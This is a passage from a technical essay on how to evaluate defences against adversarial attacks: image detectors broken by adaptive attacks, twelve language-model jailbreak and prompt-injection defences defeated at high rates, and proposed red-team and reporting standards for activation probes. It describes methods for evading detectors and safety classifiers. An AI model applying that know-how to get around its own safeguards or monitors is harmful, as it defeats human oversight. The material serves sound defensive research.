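Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The scale would make reports easier to compare if people outside the companies did some of the scoring.

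To separate the strength of a probe from the effect of secrecy, testers would have to attack the same probe with different amounts of access. The model and the threshold should stay fixed, with a refusal rate of perhaps 0.05%, and every group should get the same questions and the same number of hours. Four groups would be enough:

- testers with ordinary accounts, subject to bans and rate limits
- testers with accounts that the company has promised not to ban
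- testers who also see the probe's score for each exchange
- testers with the weights of the model and the probe

The company would not have to publish any weights, because a body such as AISI could run the last test on the company's premises and release only the success rates. If the four groups got harmful answers to 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% of the questions, the probe's protection would depend on secrecy and bans, and most of it would be lost if the weights leaked. Rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 6% would mean that the probe is strong even without secrecy or bans, which no image detector in the 2017 study was.

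Giving testers more access would also reduce the number of attempts needed. Ordinary red-teamers would need roughly three million attempts, about 15 times as many as Anthropic collected, to confirm that the probe-based system's true rate of vulnerabilities is 0.0051 per thousand attempts rather than the previous system's 0.0088. Attackers with the weights should succeed far more often, so a few hundred of their attempts could show whether one detector is better than another.

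## Does training a detector on attacks make it hold?

Of the nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, only the two forms of adversarial training worked as their designers had claimed. A detector can be trained in the same way, by generating attacks against it as it learns and correcting its mistakes. Metzen and colleagues tried a simple version in 2017. The most careful attempt on images, in 2019, produced a detector that resisted attacks better than the other detectors, though not as well as its designers reported.

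### One detector for each class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) train a separate detector for every class, so CIFAR-10 needs ten. The truck detector learns to accept real photographs of trucks. It also learns to reject pictures of everything else, after an attacker has altered them to look as much like trucks to the detector as possible. The training for class $k$ minimises

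$$\mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big]$$

where $h_k$ is the detector, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The loss $L$ is large when the detector gives the wrong answer. The method is asymmetrical because the attacker alters only the images from other classes.

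The truck detector needs to reject only those altered pictures that the classifier labels "truck". Yin and colleagues dropped this condition, which lets the detectors train without the classifier. A detector that handles all permitted changes also handles the subset that fools the classifier.

In the integrated version of the method, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. The generative version has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

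Yin and colleagues tested their detectors thoroughly by the standards of the time. They trained the CIFAR-10 detectors against PGD with 40 steps, then attacked those for the first two classes with up to 500 steps. The AUCs stayed at about 92% and 95%. Their attacker needed an average L2 distortion of 1.5 to evade the generative version every time when it was set to accept 95% of real CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner had needed 1.1 against the dropout detector, the strongest of the ten they tested on that dataset.

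The paper says the method "provides performance guarantee" against changes within a set limit. But it reports only the results of attacks, with no proof that covers every such change, and a better attack can lower the measured performance.

### The flaw in the designers' attack

Tramèr and colleagues included this defence among their thirteen and at first expected it to resist them. The detectors were ordinary networks with nothing to disturb a gradient, and the designers had built an attack on the whole system. The problem was in the quantity that the attack maximised. Against the integrated version, it was

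$$\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_y & \text{if the classifier still gives the correct label } y\\[2pt] \max_{i\neq y}h_i(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attack changes the label, then raises the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. But the system uses only the detector for the classifier's chosen label. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a cat "truck", the truck detector's score is −3, the ship detector's is −1, and the system rejects scores below 0. The attack raises the ship detector's score because it is higher, perhaps to 2. This improves the loss by 3, but the truck detector's score is still −3, so the system rejects the image.

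The attack on the generative version had a similar flaw, because it only maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the scores are 3 for cat and 1 for truck, raising both by 2 improves the attack's loss by 2, but the system still answers "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues considered raising the score of whichever detector matched the current label. They rejected this because the label can switch from "truck" to "ship" during the search, which wastes the work done on the truck detector. Instead they fixed a target class $t$ in advance and maximised

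$$\begin{cases}Z(x')_t-\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i & \text{while this lead is below } \kappa\\[2pt] h_t(x') & \text{once it reaches } \kappa\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that stops the new label from being too fragile. They ran this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes, with 100 steps each time, and kept the best result. For the generative version, they replaced the classifier's logits with the detectors' scores.

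The attack could change pixel values by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the detectors were set to reject 5% of legitimate images. Robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails, fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative version.

Neither figure reached zero, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower them much further. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. When an attacker may change a picture without limit to get it past one of the detectors, the result is a recognisable image of that detector's class. Other researchers had seen the same effect in robust classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that these results are reasons for confidence but not a proof.

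Training on attacks therefore gave these detectors some protection, which most of the detectors in earlier sections lacked. But 37% is less than the 47% that Mądry's classifier achieves at the same limit without being able to reject anything. Rejection should make the task easier, since Tramèr's theorem suggests that it lets a classifier tolerate about twice the distortion.

The way each detector is trained may explain part of the shortfall. The cat detector learns to accept untouched cats and reject altered pictures of other things, but it never sees an altered cat. An attacker can therefore alter a picture of a cat to lower the cat detector's score while raising the truck detector's. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that training every detector on altered versions of every image might work better. That would mean more training for a method that already needs one adversarially trained network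 per class, a requirement Yin and colleagues called a major drawback.

### Training on a stronger attack

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* describes a simpler method, RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains one separate network to tell altered images from real ones. That network takes the image as input, not the classifier's activations. The researchers tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

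When first trained on images from ordinary PGD, every detector had an AUC of 100% against PGD. Most had an AUC of 0% against the selective and orthogonal attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues, which target the classifier and detector together. This is much worse than guessing, because these detectors scored every altered image as more legitimate than every real one.

RADAR then continues training the detector, generating new orthogonal attacks against it as it improves. Afterwards the average AUC against both attacks was 98% or higher on all three datasets. With the detectors set to flag 5% of legitimate images, the attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two. The detectors also worked on attacks against classifiers other than the one used in their training.

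These results are hard to reconcile with what is known about classifiers. For the CIFAR-10 detector built on the VGG-13 network, the classifier mislabels 5.8% of unaltered images, and the detector wrongly flags 5% and misses almost no attacks, so together they handle about 89% of images correctly. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies that a classifier exists that labels 89% of images correctly under changes of up to 8. The six designs imply accuracies of 81% to 89%, but the best real classifier in the RobustBench ranking described below reaches 74%.

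Judging by the paper's own results, a weak attack is the likelier explanation. The attacks generally succeeded less often when allowed larger changes, although a larger limit can only help an attacker. This is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. The researchers also took the attack's stalled progress after a few steps as evidence of a robust detector, but a search that had got stuck would look the same. Both attacks in the evaluation came from the same family, and the detectors had been trained on one of them.

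RADAR still shows that a detector trained on one attack can fail completely on another. A better attack is needed to tell whether continued training fixed the weakness or only stopped these two attacks from exploiting it.

### How far adversarial training has come

Adversarial training of classifiers has a more reliable record, because researchers have agreed on how to measure it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It accepts only classifiers that have generally nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation when labelling an image. These rules exclude most of the defences that hid their gradients in 2018. It also publishes a lower figure for a model if someone finds a better attack on it.

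The table shows how the best results on CIFAR-10 have changed over time, for attacks that can alter each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The 2018 row is Mądry's network, tested with the attacks of that time, and a stronger test could only lower its figure.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87% | 47% |
| 2019 | 90% | 60% |
| 2020 | 91% | 66% |
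| 2023 | 93% | 71% |
| 2024 | 94% | 74% |

An undefended network scores 95% on ordinary images and 0% on attacked ones. Since 2018, accuracy on attacked images has risen 27 points, and accuracy on ordinary images has also improved. Much of the gain on attacked images came from larger networks and more training images, including images made by generative models.

The 2024 result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which also projects that this approach's accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90%. People in a small study also labelled about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one attack in ten altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The paper concludes that reaching this level will take more efficient training and better network designs, because scaling up existing methods would not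 be enough.

Adversarial training works, but progress has been slow. After years of effort, the best classifier still fails on about a quarter of small images from ten categories when an attacker may change each colour value by about 3% of its range. This progress has also been in classifiers, not detectors. Tramèr and colleagues note that tools like AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many detectors, so detectors have lacked the common test that made classifiers comparable.

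Adding another defence to adversarial training can also undo some of its benefit, as it did with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. ME-Net with adversarial training had 50% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 32%, whereas the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. The attack used in training was probably too weak to find the worst images.

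### Twelve language-model defences

The broadest test of language-model defences against informed attackers is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. They attacked twelve published defences with automated methods and, for some, with a competition that drew more than 500 people. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. Ten were tested against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The table gives the results against attacks adapted to each defence.

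| Defence | What it does | Threat tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted parts of the prompt | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to disrupt its harmful states | Jailbreaks | 100% |
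| StruQ | Trains the model on simulated injections | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on simulated injections | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
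| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Earlier tests had often found much lower attack success rates. On a fixed set of attacks, MetaSecAlign let 2% through, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%. Nasr and colleagues measured the Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rates themselves, on the same benchmark where their own attacks then succeeded more than 95% of the time.

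Only one of the study's twelve defences, circuit breakers, works on the model's activations, and it reshapes them instead of reading them as a probe would. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about jailbreak detectors that read activations, and that evidence rests on the argument that a detector is a neural network like any other.

The most relevant result is for circuit breakers. Schwinn had already broken this defence using access to the model's internals, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring. But HarmBench measures whether the model complied, so the figure doesn't show whether the answers were as good as an undefended model's.

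Nasr and colleagues liken the three defences that retrain the model to early adversarial training on images, which used fixed or weak attacks. They add that even when attacks were generated during training, image classifiers became robust only to the kind of attack used. Three of the four separate classifiers also learned from collections of known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked harmless out of context, so catching them would have meant flagging many more legitimate inputs.

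This last difficulty is partly specific to prompt injection. Whether an instruction to delete a file is malicious can depend on who wrote it, which the text alone may not show. Instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, are harmful whoever asked for them. A probe applied to a model's answers may therefore have more useful information than the four classifiers had.

The RADAR experiments show that a detector can become highly specialised to the attacks in its training data. Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes without any jailbreaks, but attacks designed against the probes still evaded them.

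Training language models with the method that worked for images would take a great deal of computation, so some defenders change the activations directly during training instead. Yin and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they dropped a condition and trained against a larger set of attacks, but their larger set was certain to contain every real attack. A defender who allows only small changes to activations may miss states that real prompts can produce. One who allows large changes may train the model against states that harmless requests also produce, and damage its ordinary answers.

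### What a credible test has to report

Image researchers can compare two classifiers because they test them on the same dataset, with the same limit on how much an attack can change an image and the same simple definition of success. Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure for language-model defences and had to use different benchmarks for different defences, so their twelve results can't be used to rank the defences. Until there is a shared standard, each paper on a representation-level defence has to state its own test data, limits on the attacker and definition of success.

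The most important part of evaluating a defence is an attack designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Good results against older attacks, including adaptive attacks on other defences, are therefore only a sanity check. Automated tools do not replace attacks designed by hand. AutoAttack had been used to evaluate four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it only partially broke two that they broke completely.

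A report should also say how hard the attackers tried, and plot their success against their effort. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for language-model agents by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses an automated attacker that adapts to the defender's earlier responses. Its success rate on the first attempt alone is 0% to 1%, so a test that stopped there would make a weak defence look almost perfect. Human effort matters too. On a selection of cases in the study by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

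When an attack fails, readers need evidence that it was a good attack. Tramèr and colleagues provided some in their test of Yin's detectors by showing that extra steps and restarts changed the result by only about one point. The equivalent for a probe would be to show that the same attack defeats the model when the probe is switched off, that more attempts never make the attack less successful, and that the attack can evade the probe when it no longer has to get harmful help from the model. An attack that fails this last test is probably stuck, because harmless text already evades the probe.

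The defence also needs to be compared with the same model without it. Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen image defences, blends each picture with several others before classifying it. Its designers applied it to an adversarially trained network and reported roughly 57% accuracy against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%. The network alone had 42.5%, so almost all of the remaining accuracy came from the adversarial training. Circuit breakers or a probe should likewise be compared with the model's existing refusals.

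Each success rate should come with the false positive rate at the same threshold, measured on ordinary traffic and on harmless questions about the same subjects as the harmful ones. Many of the image tests used a 5% false positive rate, a hundred times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's deployed system refuses. A detector that resists attacks only at 5% has not been shown to work at a rate a busy service could accept.

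Designers who trained on attacks should keep whole types of attack out of the training and report the results on those separately. Leaving out individual prompts is not enough, because two prompts from the same method may differ in little but the topic. Designers should also run a new attack after all training has finished. If they use the retraining test that Bailey and colleagues proposed, they should report how much effort the next successful attack took after each round of retraining.

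Judging a model's answers takes more care than comparing two image labels. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as automatic judges can be fooled, and that attacks optimised against a judge may be scored as successes without producing anything harmful. A credible report includes human checks of the successes and scores for how useful the answers are.

Finally, people who did not build the defence should attack it. Tramèr and colleagues could do this because the designers of all thirteen defences released their code or shared it on request. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. Nasr and colleagues ask designers of language-model defences to go further by fully describing how their defences work and making them easy for people to attack by hand. Outsiders could often check claims about image defences within months of publication, but most of the probes that companies have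 deployed have not had that scrutiny.
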